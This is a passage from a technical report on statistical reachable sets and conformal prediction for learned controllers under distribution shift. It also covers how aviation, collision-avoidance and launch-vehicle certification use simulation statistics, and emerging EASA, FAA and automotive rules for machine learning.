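e(k) = Σᵢ Aᵏ⁻¹⁻ⁱ w(i) + Σᵢ Aᵏ⁻¹⁻ⁱ ΔM [x̂(i); u(i)]

where i runs from 0 to k − 1, u is the input, and ΔM is the difference between the plant's true coefficients and the fitted ones. The first sum contains only noise. Starting states and inputs affect only the second sum, where ΔM multiplies them. With a perfect model, the scores would have the same distribution under every controller.

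If the model error can contribute at most ρ to any score, a threshold of q̂ + 2ρ gives a valid guarantee for every controller that respects the input limits. One ρ allows for calibration scores in which the model error cancelled some of the noise, and the other allows for the model error in the new trajectory. Huang and colleagues do not give a method for bounding ρ from data, which they leave to future work. Their experiment uses q̂ as the threshold, so it provides evidence rather than proof for a changed controller.

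### The controller-change experiment

The experiment uses the same five-variable linear system and five-step horizon as the comparison with matrix zonotopes, but with Gaussian noise. The 100 training and 100 calibration trajectories start from states drawn uniformly from a box, with inputs drawn uniformly from their permitted range. The target is again 95% coverage with 95% confidence.

Huang and colleagues compare CDDR with two methods that calibrate the states directly. The model-based one scores a trajectory by how far it strays outside the sets that the fitted model predicts. The model-free one scales a box around the average training state at each step. Each was tested on 10,000 trajectories per distribution, and the table gives averages over 20 calibration sets:

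| Test trajectories | CDDR | Direct, model-based | Direct, model-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as the calibration data | 100.00% | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| Starts only at corners of the box | 99.98% | 62.1% | 73.8% |
| Inputs from a feedback controller | 100.00% | 97.0% | 83.0% |
| Corner start and constant extreme input | 100.00% | 66.7% | 11.3% |
| Volume of the final set | 0.0036 | 0.00062 | 0.00059 |

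The hardest test uses the initial state and input that drive the noise-free system furthest from its central path. The resulting trajectories stay near the edge of the predicted sets, where calibration trajectories rarely go.

CDDR achieves its coverage with a set that has about six times the volume, or about 1.4 times the width in each dimension. A larger set would cover more trajectories in any case, so the coverage of the scores is a better test of the idea. The threshold is the second-largest of 100 scores and should cover 98.0% of new scores on average. It covered 98.0%, 97.7%, 98.1% and 97.9% in the four tests, so the change of controller hardly affected the calibration.

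This is strong evidence for a plant that a linear model fits well, but a neural control loop is harder in two ways. First, surrogates that predict a whole flight from its starting state have the old controller built in, so retraining the controller changes their errors. Similarly, the margins that Nath and colleagues reuse across tasks are valid only for reference paths from the same planner. Second, CDDR's sets cover every permitted input sequence. This enlarges the sets only slightly over five steps, but over the quadrotor's 50 steps they would include flights in which the controller never corrects a tilt. CDDR also assumes that the noise stays the same, which may not hold if a new controller flies faster through turbulent air.

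### Allowing for a shift of a stated size

Robust conformal inference allows the distribution to change but assumes a limit on the size of the change. Hashemi and colleagues measure the change with a divergence between the simulated and deployed distributions. The simplest choice is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

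If this distance is at most τ, a set that covers a share c of simulated trajectories covers at least c − τ of real ones. To guarantee 1 − ε in service, the engineer therefore needs a threshold with coverage 1 − ε + τ in simulation. For a 95% guarantee on average over calibration sets, this gives:

| Allowed shift τ | Coverage needed in simulation | Threshold among 1,000 sorted scores | Fewest calibration trajectories |
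|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 951st | 19 |
| 0.03 | 98% | 981st | 49 |
| 0.04 | 99% | 991st | 99 |
| 0.049 | 99.9% | 1,000th | 999 |
| 0.05 | 100% | none | none |

Hashemi and colleagues use a slightly more cautious formula, which gives the 982nd score for τ = 0.03. At τ = 0.05 no finite margin is enough, however many trajectories the engineer simulates, because the assumption then allows 5% of real flights to behave in ways that never occur in simulation. Those flights could end up outside any bounded set.

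Their experiments made the simulated noise stronger after calibration:

| System | Increase in noise | Estimated shift | Allowed shift | Guaranteed coverage | Scores within ordinary threshold | Scores within raised threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 34% | 0.14 | 0.15 | 80% | 70.9% | 88.6% |
| Quadcopter | 48% | 0.24 | 0.25 | 70% | 49.6% | 80.5% |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 38% | 0.21 | 0.225 | 77% | 55.7% | 95.9% |

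The raised thresholds met their guarantees, but the ordinary ones did not. The quadcopter's flowpipes were larger than necessary, so they contained all 10,000 test trajectories with either threshold. The oscillator's flowpipe had little excess size, and with the ordinary threshold it covered only 56.5% of trajectories.

The correction lowers the guarantees substantially, to between 70% and 80%. Increasing the noise by a third shifts the distribution by about 0.14, which rules out a 95% guarantee. Hashemi and colleagues (2025) allowed a shift of 0.04 for the powertrain with 27 state variables and kept the guarantee at 95%. This required 99% coverage in simulation, which meant using roughly the 100th-highest of 10,000 scores as the threshold instead of the 500th-highest.

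### Finding out how large the shift is

Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the shift is usually unknown in advance. In their experiments, they created the shift themselves and estimated its size from 300,000 trajectories. An engineer with that many real flights could calibrate on them directly, without correcting for the shift.

The guarantee depends only on how much more often real scores exceed the threshold than simulated ones, so measuring that difference alone can be enough. But measuring it means flying the real aircraft and counting how often its scores exceed the threshold, which is the holdout method. Robust inference then adds little to the results of those flights.

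*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) compares the simulator with reality one step at a time. It bounds the gap between their average next states as a function of the current state and input, with a stated confidence. Unlike a single τ, this bound shows where the simulator is inaccurate. However, it relies on a limit on how quickly the dynamics vary, and tightening it requires denser sampling of the state space, which is infeasible for 12 state variables.

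### Reweighting the calibration data

Weighted conformal prediction can correct for a change in distribution, but Huang and colleagues note that it requires known likelihood ratios. The method weights each calibration trajectory by its likelihood ratio, which is its probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one, and sets the threshold to a quantile of the weighted scores.

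The ratios are easy to compute if only the starting states change. Suppose the quadrotor's calibration flights start uniformly in the six-dimensional box, but flights in service start uniformly in the middle half of each range. Calibration flights from that inner region get a weight of 64 and all others get zero. About 16 of 1,000 calibration flights then have nonzero weight, fewer than the 19 needed for a 95% guarantee.

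A new controller is harder to correct for. If both controllers choose their inputs at random with known probabilities, the plant's probabilities cancel, and a trajectory's weight is the product, over all steps, of the new controller's probability of choosing the input divided by the old controller's. Ratios of 1.2 at each of 50 steps multiply to about 9,100, so a few trajectories can dominate the result. If the new controller is deterministic, as the quadrotor's is, the old data may contain no trajectory that it could have produced. For this reason, weighting would have failed in all three of Huang and colleagues' shifted tests. For example, a start exactly at a corner of the box has probability zero under the calibration distribution.

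### Measured coverage on physical systems

Measurements on physical systems are much rarer than simulations, and they cover very few runs. *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* includes a test on a car one-tenth of normal size, with motion-capture cameras recording its position and heading. The sets came from three runs, which supplied 261 one-step samples, and the test used one further run:

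| Promised coverage | Observed coverage |
|---|---|
| 90% | 96.4% |
| 95% | 98.2% |
| 99% | 98.2% |

The paper concludes that the guarantee holds on real data, but the observed coverage of the 99% set is below its target. One test run is too little data to show whether the guarantee holds. The percentages are consistent with a run of 56 steps in which the state was outside the first set at two steps and outside each of the others at one. Even if the true coverage were 99% and the steps were independent, there would be a 43% chance of at least one miss in 56 steps. If coverage is measured over whole trajectories, the only test run counts as a miss for all three sets. The experiment does show that runs differ, since sets fitted to a single run were too small for the others.

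*Conformal Koopman for Embedded Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2026) tests a bound on tracking error with a real drone flying circles in several planes. The bound came from calibration on a learned surrogate in simulation, and the measured error stayed below it on every circle. This is encouraging, though the bound may be loose, since the error never reached it.

*ELLIPSE* (2026) tests 90% prediction sets for the waypoints of a robot on stairs while an operator deliberately drives it with sharp turns and zigzags. For one predictor, recalibrating on data altered to resemble such conditions greatly improved coverage, but only by making the sets much larger. An online method's coverage came closest to 90%, but the method needed the true waypoints during the run, which a deployed robot would not have.

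The clearest failure comes from a perception system. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) studies networks that estimate a spacecraft's position and orientation from images. The 90% regions, calibrated on synthetic images, worked well on other synthetic images. But they contained the true orientation for only 9% to 13% of real images taken under a lamp that imitates the sun, and 21% to 27% of those taken under softer light. Training on more varied synthetic images raised these ranges only to 13–15% and 33–38%.

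Because coverage fell from 90% to at most 13%, the total variation distance between synthetic and sunlit images is at least 0.77. With a shift that large, robust conformal inference could guarantee at most 23% coverage. Restoring 90% coverage under the lamp would require enlarging the regions until each contained about 78% of all possible orientations, which would make them almost useless to a docking controller.

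### What a few dozen physical runs can confirm

A small number of real runs is enough to expose failures as large as these. If the true coverage were 66.7%, as in the hardest test of the model-based sets, 30 independent runs would almost certainly include a miss. Smaller losses are much easier to overlook:

| True coverage of whole runs | Chance that 30 runs show no miss |
|---|---|
| 99% | 74% |
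| 95% | 21% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 66.7% | 0.0005% |

Thirty runs without a miss establish coverage of at least 90.5% with 95% confidence. With one miss, the figure drops to about 85%. Confirming 99% coverage at the same confidence takes 299 runs without a miss. The runs also have to represent the conditions of use, so thirty flights in the same hall on one afternoon provide no evidence about wind, worn motors or a different payload.

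Simulators can make a small number of physical runs more informative. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) combines physical tests with results from several simulators, and its certificates were the tightest on nearly all tasks and sample sizes. For a humanoid robot following commands, it used three simulator variants with different physical parameters, such as joint damping. The certificates concern performance measures and don't provide a reachable set.

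For a modest coverage target, an engineer can avoid the simulator's errors by training the surrogate in simulation and calibrating it on real flights. The 59 flights needed for 95% coverage with 95% confidence take about five minutes of total flight time. The engineer would have to repeat these flights after retraining the controller.

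## Certified control systems approved partly on simulation statistics

Since the 1960s, aviation authorities have accepted evidence from many simulated runs backed by a few physical ones. *AC-20-57* (1968), an advisory circular on automatic landing from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), let applicants use a computer to calculate how widely touchdown points scatter and verify the results with real landings. The calculation had to include the most adverse practical combination of wind conditions, with headwinds of up to 25 knots and crosswinds of up to 15. Authorities have since set numerical limits for landing systems, and engineers use similar statistics for collision avoidance and launch vehicles.

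### Automatic landing: average risk and limit risk

In *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lists the acceptable probabilities of a bad touchdown:

| Event | Average risk | Limit risk |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 60 m past the runway threshold | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Touchdown more than 823 m past the threshold | 10⁻⁶ | not applicable |
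| Touchdown more than 914 m past the threshold | not applicable | 10⁻⁵ |
| Outer landing gear more than 21 m from the centerline | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Load above the structural limit | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Wingtip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

For the average risk, every variable follows its probability distribution. The variables include wind, weight, center of gravity, flap settings, the guidance signal and equipment tolerances. For the limit risk, the applicant holds one variable at its most adverse value while the others vary at random. If V₁, V₂, … are the variables, the two risks are

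average risk = P(bad touchdown)

limit risk = the largest value of P(bad touchdown | Vⱼ = v) over all variables j and permitted values v

Suppose the center of gravity is at its rear limit in one landing in 1,000. An average-risk criterion of 10⁻⁶ would allow a risk of 10⁻³ on those landings if all the others were safe. The limit-risk criterion caps the risk on those landings at 10⁻⁵, however rare they are. The limit-risk criterion alone would be too lenient, because it would allow a risk of 10⁻⁵ on every landing. The two criteria combine worst-case reasoning about one variable with probabilistic reasoning about the rest.

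The protection is weaker when several variables are extreme at once. If two independent variables each reach their worst value in one landing in 1,000, the limit risk still allows a 1% chance of a bad touchdown when both do so together. For a quadrotor controller that fails only from one corner of its starting box, holding one coordinate at its upper edge raises the chance of failure from one in a million to just one in 100,000, so a limit-risk test could easily miss the problem.

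The average risk also covers all the runways where the aircraft may land. An airline that uses one difficult runway every day needs a figure for that runway, and EASA accepts the limit risks as the criteria in such cases. For wind, EASA adjusts the average risk by the cumulative probability of reported wind instead of using the fixed limit values.

The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* has the same average values and adds a requirement for satellite-based guidance. Undetected faults in satellites or ground receivers can cause navigation errors. For any size of error that such a fault could produce, the applicant must show that the risk of a bad touchdown is at most 10⁻⁵ (10⁻⁶ for a wingtip strike). The calculation must assume that the fault has occurred, but it may include the probability that a monitor detects it. The FAA thus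 treats the fault as nondeterministic and the wind as stochastic.

### How a hundred landings support a claim of one in a million

Showing a risk below 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence takes about 3 million simulated landings without a bad touchdown, according to the failure-free formula. EASA notes that flight-test programs have typically used 100 real landings. If all 100 were good, they would show only that the risk is below 3%. The real landings are used to check the simulator, which then supplies the statistics.

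Simulation with human pilots can't reach such numbers. For head-up displays that guide a pilot who lands by hand, the FAA typically expects at least 1,000 simulated landings and 100 real ones. Even if all 1,000 simulated landings are good, counting failures shows only that the risk is at most 0.3%. To show that it is as low as 10⁻⁶, the applicant has to assume how touchdown points are distributed far from the average.

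EASA also limits how far a simulator may extrapolate beyond the flight tests. Applicants should normally fly in steady winds up to the limit they want approved. If they cannot find such winds, EASA may accept four landings in winds of at least 80% of that limit. Applicants must then show that the simulation matches these landings and that the system still has spare control authority.

For high airports, the permitted extrapolation shrinks with altitude:

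| Airport elevation to approve | Elevation of the real landings |
|---|---|
| 5,500 ft | sea level |
| 8,000 ft | 5,000 ft |
| 10,000 ft | 9,000 ft |
| 11,000 ft | 11,000 ft |

Each approval typically takes 10 to 15 landings at the elevation in the second column. At 11,000 feet and above, EASA gives no credit for simulation.

### Collision avoidance: 140 million simulations

Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision threatens. The established system, TCAS, follows hand-written rules, while its successor, ACAS X, uses an optimized table. To compute the table, developers divide the possible encounters into a finite set of states, work backward from collisions and store a penalty for each piece of advice in each state (Katz, Moss and colleagues, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2025). In flight, the system averages these penalties over the states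 the aircraft might be in and selects the advice with the lowest average.

The certified ACAS X logic contains no neural network, so its approval is no precedent for approving a neural controller. Researchers trained networks to compress the logic's lookup tables, and these networks, including those for the VerticalCAS benchmark, became popular test cases for verification tools.

Safety studies of these systems depend on simulation because flight tests can examine only a few situations, as *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (2008) points out. An encounter model supplies the distribution P. The US model, built from nine months of radar tracks, consists of two Bayesian networks, which are graphs of variables and the probabilities that link them. One network generates the starting positions and speeds of two aircraft, and the other generates changes in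 their motion at each time step.

The main safety measure is the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Two aircraft have a near mid-air collision if they come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. According to Katz and colleagues, earlier simulations suggest that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and about 62 if both do and their pilots follow its advice.

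The most detailed figures for ACAS Xa, the airliner version of ACAS X, come from EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022). EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organization, built its model from 12 million flight hours of radar data. The safety version of the model used 22,876 close encounters from that data. EUROCONTROL then ran about 140 million combinations of encounters and system behaviors, which took three months on cloud computers. For comparison, Lincoln Laboratory (2018), a US research center, used 500,000 sampled encounters to test the safety of TCAS version 7.1.

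EUROCONTROL describes its encounters as equivalent to 30 billion flight hours. It reached that figure by simulating only aircraft on course to pass within 500 feet horizontally. Both systems give only vertical advice, so they rarely change the horizontal distance, and encounters with wider spacing would almost never become near collisions. Leaving out these harmless cases avoids most of the runs, as in the wind example where failures required five strong gusts.

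The simulations represent 30 billion flight hours, 2,500 times the 12 million hours in the radar recordings. A dangerous pattern that occurs once in 100 million flight hours would have an 89% chance of never appearing in the recordings, although 30 billion real hours would contain about 300 cases. The model can recombine recorded features into new encounters, but it may not produce this pattern at the right rate. EUROCONTROL had two outside organizations check samples of the encounters, and it recommends monitoring the system in service.

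The claim is a comparison with TCAS. EUROCONTROL found a safety improvement of 16% to 24% when pilots follow the advice, with about 60% fewer instructions to maneuver. In simulated encounters where one pilot ignores the advice, the improvement was about 47%. This second test resembles a limit risk because it holds one variable at an adverse value. A comparison requires a less accurate encounter model than an absolute probability does, because both systems are tested on the same encounters and some of the model's errors affect them equally.

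TCAS did better than ACAS Xa between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system and both pilots complied. EUROCONTROL still recommended accepting ACAS Xa, because this deficit was at most a tenth of the overall benefit and ACAS Xa did better when a pilot did not comply.

Katz and colleagues report that the ACAS Xa team also flew 279 scripted encounters with real aircraft, which revealed performance problems and provided data to check the simulators. A nine-month evaluation in ordinary US operations then led to changes in the traffic alerts and tracking software. Simulating the advisory logic is a poor test of the tracking software. EUROCONTROL notes that developers tested the tracking software on only tens of thousands of flight hours, and cites two recent tracking bugs in TCAS equipment that took more than a year to find and fix despite careful validation.

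The FAA has a technical standard for ACAS Xa equipment. In Europe, EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2023-04* (2023) proposed introducing the system, and a later formal EASA opinion would let aircraft carry either TCAS 7.1 or ACAS Xa.

### Launch vehicles: 852 runs without a failure

In *Applying Monte Carlo Simulation to Launch Vehicle Design and Requirements Verification*, Hanson and Beard describe how NASA verifies requirements for rockets. Their main example is Ares I, which NASA later canceled, so it illustrates verification practice rather than a completed approval. A typical requirement is that a rocket reach its orbit, or stay within a load limit, in a given percentage of simulated flights "with 10% consumer risk". Consumer risk is the probability of accepting a design that does not meet the requirement. It corresponds to δ, so 10% consumer risk means 90% confidence.

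For 99.73% success, the permitted failure probability is 0.27%. The failure-free formula then gives

N ≥ ln 0.1 / ln 0.9973 = 851.7

The formula that gave 59 flights for the quadrotor's tube gives 852 runs here, so a tube whose radius is the highest of 852 launch scores has 99.73% coverage with 90% confidence.

The equivalence continues when the engineer allows failures. Hanson and Beard's sample sizes for a pass or fail test are also the sample sizes for a tube based on a lower-ranked score:

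| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Score that sets the tube's radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 852 | Highest |
| 1 | 1,440 | Second-highest |
| 2 | 1,970 | Third-highest |
| 3 | 2,473 | Fourth-highest |

A test with few runs often rejects good designs, a risk Hanson and Beard call producer risk. With two failures allowed in 2,000 runs, a rocket with a true failure probability of 0.20% meets the requirement but fails the test about 75% of the time. With 44 failures allowed in 20,000 runs, it fails about 25% of the time, while the consumer risk remains 10%. Extra runs can therefore save engineers from strengthening a rocket that already meets the requirement.

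Hanson and Beard also distinguish between quantities that vary from flight to flight and those that are fixed once a rocket is built. An engine's burn rate may be unknown during design, but each rocket has one burn rate, which tests reveal before launch. If the simulation drew every quantity at random, the overall failure rate could be 0.135% even if the heaviest and slowest tenth of rockets failed 1.35% of the time. The engineers therefore define a few fixed vehicle models, such as "heavy/slow" and "light/fast", and run a separate simulation for each, randomly varying only what is still uncertain on launch day.

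This is close to EASA's limit risk, except that the fixed models are not absolute worst cases. For each model, the engineers choose how extreme the rocket's performance should be, such as the 99.73% level, and then find the most probable combination of part properties that produces it.

2,000 samples are far too few to estimate a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ by counting failures. Hanson and Beard suggest fitting a distribution to the results and extrapolating, but warn that the estimate will be very uncertain.

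### What the cases share, and what a learned controller lacks

In all three fields, engineers have to justify the distribution their simulations sample from. EASA publishes wind models for landing, EUROCONTROL used recorded traffic, and rocket engineers weigh parts and test engines. A neural landing controller that receives the same measurements as a conventional autopilot could use the same wind models. One that lands by camera would also need a distribution that is much harder to justify, covering everything the camera might see, including glare, dirt and unfamiliar runway markings.

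Checking the simulator is also harder for a learned controller. EASA's allowances for wind and altitude make sense if performance changes gradually between the flight-tested conditions and the approved limits. A neural network can behave well at 80% of the wind limit, but its behavior can change sharply before 100%. Sound bounds on the network's output over that range could partly address this problem. They would not help with camera images that differ from the simulated ones, as in the spacecraft tests under a sun-like lamp.

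A fixed design is easier to achieve. Katz and colleagues explain that the industry standard for ACAS X includes the logic as computer code, so manufacturers all implement the logic that the developers tested. A network with frozen weights is as fixed as a lookup table. Retraining it produces a new design that has to be evaluated again, and a controller that keeps learning in service never has a fixed design. Repeated evaluation is not unique to neural networks, since the developers of ACAS X spent 15 months alternating between changing the logic and evaluating it again.

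The greatest difference is in independent protections. ACAS X acts only after flight planning and air traffic control have failed to keep aircraft apart. A launch team can measure the wind and postpone the flight. For automatic landing, the touchdown statistics cover normal performance, and separate, stricter requirements cover equipment failures. Some systems must be able to finish the landing after a single failure, and EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022) requires the total loss of such a system close to the ground to be "extremely remote". The pilot must also be able to disconnect the autopilot and either land or climb away.

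The quadrotor controllers in the benchmarks have no such backup. Engineers could add one, but a monitor that detects hardware faults would not detect a bad output from a network running on working hardware. A second monitor could issue a warning whenever the aircraft leaves a calibrated flowpipe. The warning would have to come early enough to be useful. At a typical descent rate of 12 feet per second, an airliner 100 feet above the runway is about eight seconds from touchdown.

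## Current rules for machine learning and the views of engineers

Engineers have assessed some landing systems, collision avoidance logic and rockets partly on simulation statistics, but none of those systems contained neural networks. Aviation authorities are now writing separate rules for learned components, and several of the main documents were still drafts in December 2026. The rules allow for statistical evidence, but they do not yet permit neural networks in functions whose failure could destroy an aircraft, whether the evidence is statistical or a proof.

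### Failure targets apply to systems

The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour applies to an event, such as losing control of an airliner, whatever combination of faults causes it. Engineers divide this limit among hardware parts with known failure rates. They do not assign a failure rate to software, because it does not wear out, and a fault in it is a design mistake that is there from the first day. Instead, software gets a design assurance level, and a higher level requires more thorough reviews and tests. For large aircraft, the usual correspondence is:

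| Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few occupants | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major, such as a significant increase in crew workload | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor, such as a slight increase in crew workload | 10⁻³ | D |

A coverage of 95% or 99.9% therefore neither meets nor misses the 10⁻⁹ limit by itself. It is one factor in a calculation for the whole system. Suppose an aircraft causes harm only after leaving its flowpipe, which happens r times per hour, and the other protections fail after a share f of these departures. The rate of harm is then r × f. For a flowpipe that covers five seconds, the other protections would have to achieve the following:

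| Coverage per five seconds | Departures per hour, at most | Failures of protection allowed for 10⁻⁵ | Failures of protection allowed for 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36 | 1 in 3.6 million | 1 in 36 billion |
| 99.9% | 0.72 | 1 in 72,000 | 1 in 720 million |
| 99.99% | 0.072 | 1 in 7,200 | 1 in 72 million |

For a controller that flies continuously, typical coverage levels mean that the other protections must provide nearly all the risk reduction. The same levels are more useful for a function that acts rarely. If a neural controller takes over once in 1,000 flight hours and stays in its flowpipe in 99.9% of those activations, it departs 10⁻⁶ times per flight hour. The calculation also requires f to be the failure rate of the protections after a departure, which may be much higher than usual. For example, a gust that pushes the aircraft out of its flowpipe may also cause the backup controller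 to fail.

### EASA's requirements for learned components

EASA's main guidance on learned components is Concept Paper Issue 02 of March 2024. When a safety assessment needs numbers, EASA expects the applicant's performance measurements to give a conservative estimate of the component's failure probability. EASA acknowledges in a footnote that relating probabilities in machine learning to safety analysis is difficult and needs more research.

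The paper also requires "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit the gap G between a network's error during development and its error in service:

P( G < ε ) > 1 − δ

The probability is over the random choice of training data, and the error is an average over inputs. EASA describes such bounds as holding for "almost all data sets on average over all inputs". Training-conditional coverage has the same two-level structure, although ε here bounds the gap between two error rates instead of the miss probability.

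EASA gives a formula based on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension d and the number of training samples N:

G < √( ( d·ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ) ) / N )

EASA notes that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data. For d = 10,000, which is close to the number of parameters in the quadrotor's controller, a million samples limit the gap only to 23 percentage points, and lowering that limit to one point takes about 1.2 billion. EASA therefore also accepts bounds from a separate test set, which do not depend on the network's complexity. By Hoeffding's inequality, 15,000 test samples are enough to limit the gap to one point at 95% confidence. The holdout method uses the same reasoning, so EASA's guidance already includes the statistics behind a sampled reachable set. The objective mentions neither reachability nor conformal prediction.

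Issue 02 gives less support to formal proof. EASA calls formal methods promising for showing that a network is robust, but says they appear "limited to local evaluations", meaning checks around individual inputs. Tools have since gone well beyond such checks for small controllers. For example, CORA's 2026 proof for the quadrotor covers the whole box of starting states over 50 control cycles.

### Two meanings of coverage

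EASA's requirements for data are harder to meet than its requirements for error bounds. The data have to cover the operational design domain, the range of conditions the component is designed for. Coverage here means that the data include every relevant condition, whereas 1 − ε is a share of trajectories. One method EASA suggests is to divide the range of each operating parameter into intervals and count the samples in each resulting cell.

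Dividing each of the quadrotor's six starting coordinates into ten intervals gives a million cells. The 59 flights that establish 95% coverage of trajectories can start in at most 59 of them. With uniform sampling, it would take about 17 million flights to have a 95% chance of starting at least once in every cell. A reachable set can therefore have a valid statistical guarantee and still rest on data that EASA would consider incomplete. An applicant could use coarser cells, but would have to justify them.

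The data must also be representative, which EASA defines as "uniformly (according to the right distribution) and independently sampled". The coverage proofs also assume that the data are sampled independently from the right distribution, P. EASA suggests checking this with standard tests that compare the distribution of a parameter, such as altitude, with the expected distribution. For wind, an engineer would have to compare longer stretches of data as well as single readings, as the drifting-vehicle example showed.

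For safety-related uses, EASA prefers test data from real operation, with synthetic data for conditions such as the edge of the flight envelope. It makes an exception for surrogate models, whose test data may all come from a high-fidelity model. The exception suits a network that approximates a simulator, but it is still necessary to show that the simulator matches the aircraft.

### Which functions the rules admit

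Under Issue 02, EASA will initially accept only learned components that contain no items at level A or B, the most critical levels. Applicants may not lower the assurance level of an item within such a component. EASA also rejects networks that continue learning in service. An autopilot that could crash an airliner by giving wrong commands would normally be level A, so its developer could not use this route, whether the evidence was a sound proof or a sampled flowpipe.

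Issue 02 covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 in June, adding reinforcement learning and advanced automation, including operations with no human user present. These additions are much closer to an autonomous neural control loop. The consultation ended on 12 August.

EASA is turning this guidance into regulation in two steps. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, with general specifications for trustworthy AI (EASA, 2026). AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA was moving toward requirements for specific areas of aviation. Applicants do not have to wait for these rules, because EASA already applies the concept papers to individual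 projects through special conditions, according to its AI roadmap.

### The FAA and the joint industry standard

The FAA started from individual applications instead of general guidance. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, compare the two approaches in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They explain that the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance keeps existing certification processes where they are adequate and begins with low-risk functions. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" systems, which are fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. The first approvals are for learned systems only.

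In meetings with industry, the FAA listed characteristics of a trained model for which applicants should set requirements and supply evidence. These characteristics include expected error, a statistical level of confidence, sensitivity to small input changes, and data that cover the valid inputs. The list does not specify which methods applicants should use. A calibrated reachable set could supply evidence on expected error and confidence, and sound bounds on the network's output could supply evidence on sensitivity.

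The best-documented approval is for a Collins function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that needs far more computation. Collins chose a level D function because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. It gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating domain, its training data and process, and its test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper. This shows that the FAA will accept test evidence for a neural network, but it is weak evidence that the FAA would do so for a network in a control loop, because this one only gives advice. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not report the error rate or confidence level the FAA accepted.

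A shared standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is meant to align the two authorities. In August 2025, its developers, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), planned to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first version will cover only levels C and D because the working group has not agreed on guidance for A and B. They also report that the FAA is concerned that the draft emphasizes the development process over evaluation of the finished network. Both kinds of reachability analysis examine the finished network, so this concern should favor them.

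A sound proof has one advantage in certification. DO-333, the 2011 formal methods supplement to the avionics software standard DO-178C, counts an analysis as formal only if it is sound, meaning it never declares a false property true. A sampled set does not meet this definition, even with δ = 10⁻⁹, so an applicant would have to present it as test evidence.

Ordinary software testing cannot easily fill the gap. Engineers usually check that their tests exercise every part of a program, but Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single input can exercise every neuron in a network. Passing this check is therefore almost meaningless, and applicants need some other argument about untested inputs.

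### Standards for road vehicles

Among road vehicle standards, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a working camera system missing a pedestrian. UL 4600 calls for a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence. A statistical reachable set could be part of that argument, and the developer would have to defend the distribution it is based on to an assessor.

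ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, also lists a draft standard on functional safety and AI, ISO 22440, with an appendix on qualifying AI tools.

Assessors of automotive AI face the same questions about data as assessors in aviation. exida (2025), a safety certification company, lists three things to confirm: that developers used enough training data, that the data cover the whole operating domain, and that the situations the vehicle meets match the data. The University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) describes a method, developed with the company Wayve, for testing driving datasets against the operating domain. A Warwick professor presented the method to the UN commission that hosts international negotiations on vehicle rules. Such a test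 could support the choice of P in a reachability claim, but it does not show where the car will go.

### Studies with regulators and engineers

EASA and Collins tested formal methods in the ForMuLA study, published in April 2023. EASA reports that they used a neural network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance crews on the ground. Formal methods, supported by statistical techniques, helped them check data quality, stability, robustness and intended behavior, but they concluded that the tools needed further development to scale to larger models. The study shows that engineers and a regulator see proofs and statistics as complementary. However, the network's output does not affect its next input, so the study did not address how errors grow in a control loop.

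A later EASA research project, MLEAP, examined a case closer to control, drone collision avoidance with ACAS Xu. Its other two applications were speech recognition for air traffic control and visual inspection for maintenance. MLEAP studied how to show that data are representative and that models generalize and are robust. EASA is using the project's final report in rulemaking.

Some engineers would prefer proofs even for error bounds that are usually statistical. Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* presents a method from Collins that replaces a statistical bound and its confidence level with a mathematical guarantee. Others expect to need several methods. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a systematic literature review which concluded that no single method is enough at every level of criticality. Formal verification, runtime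 monitoring and restrictions on the system's architecture each met only some of the certification objectives.

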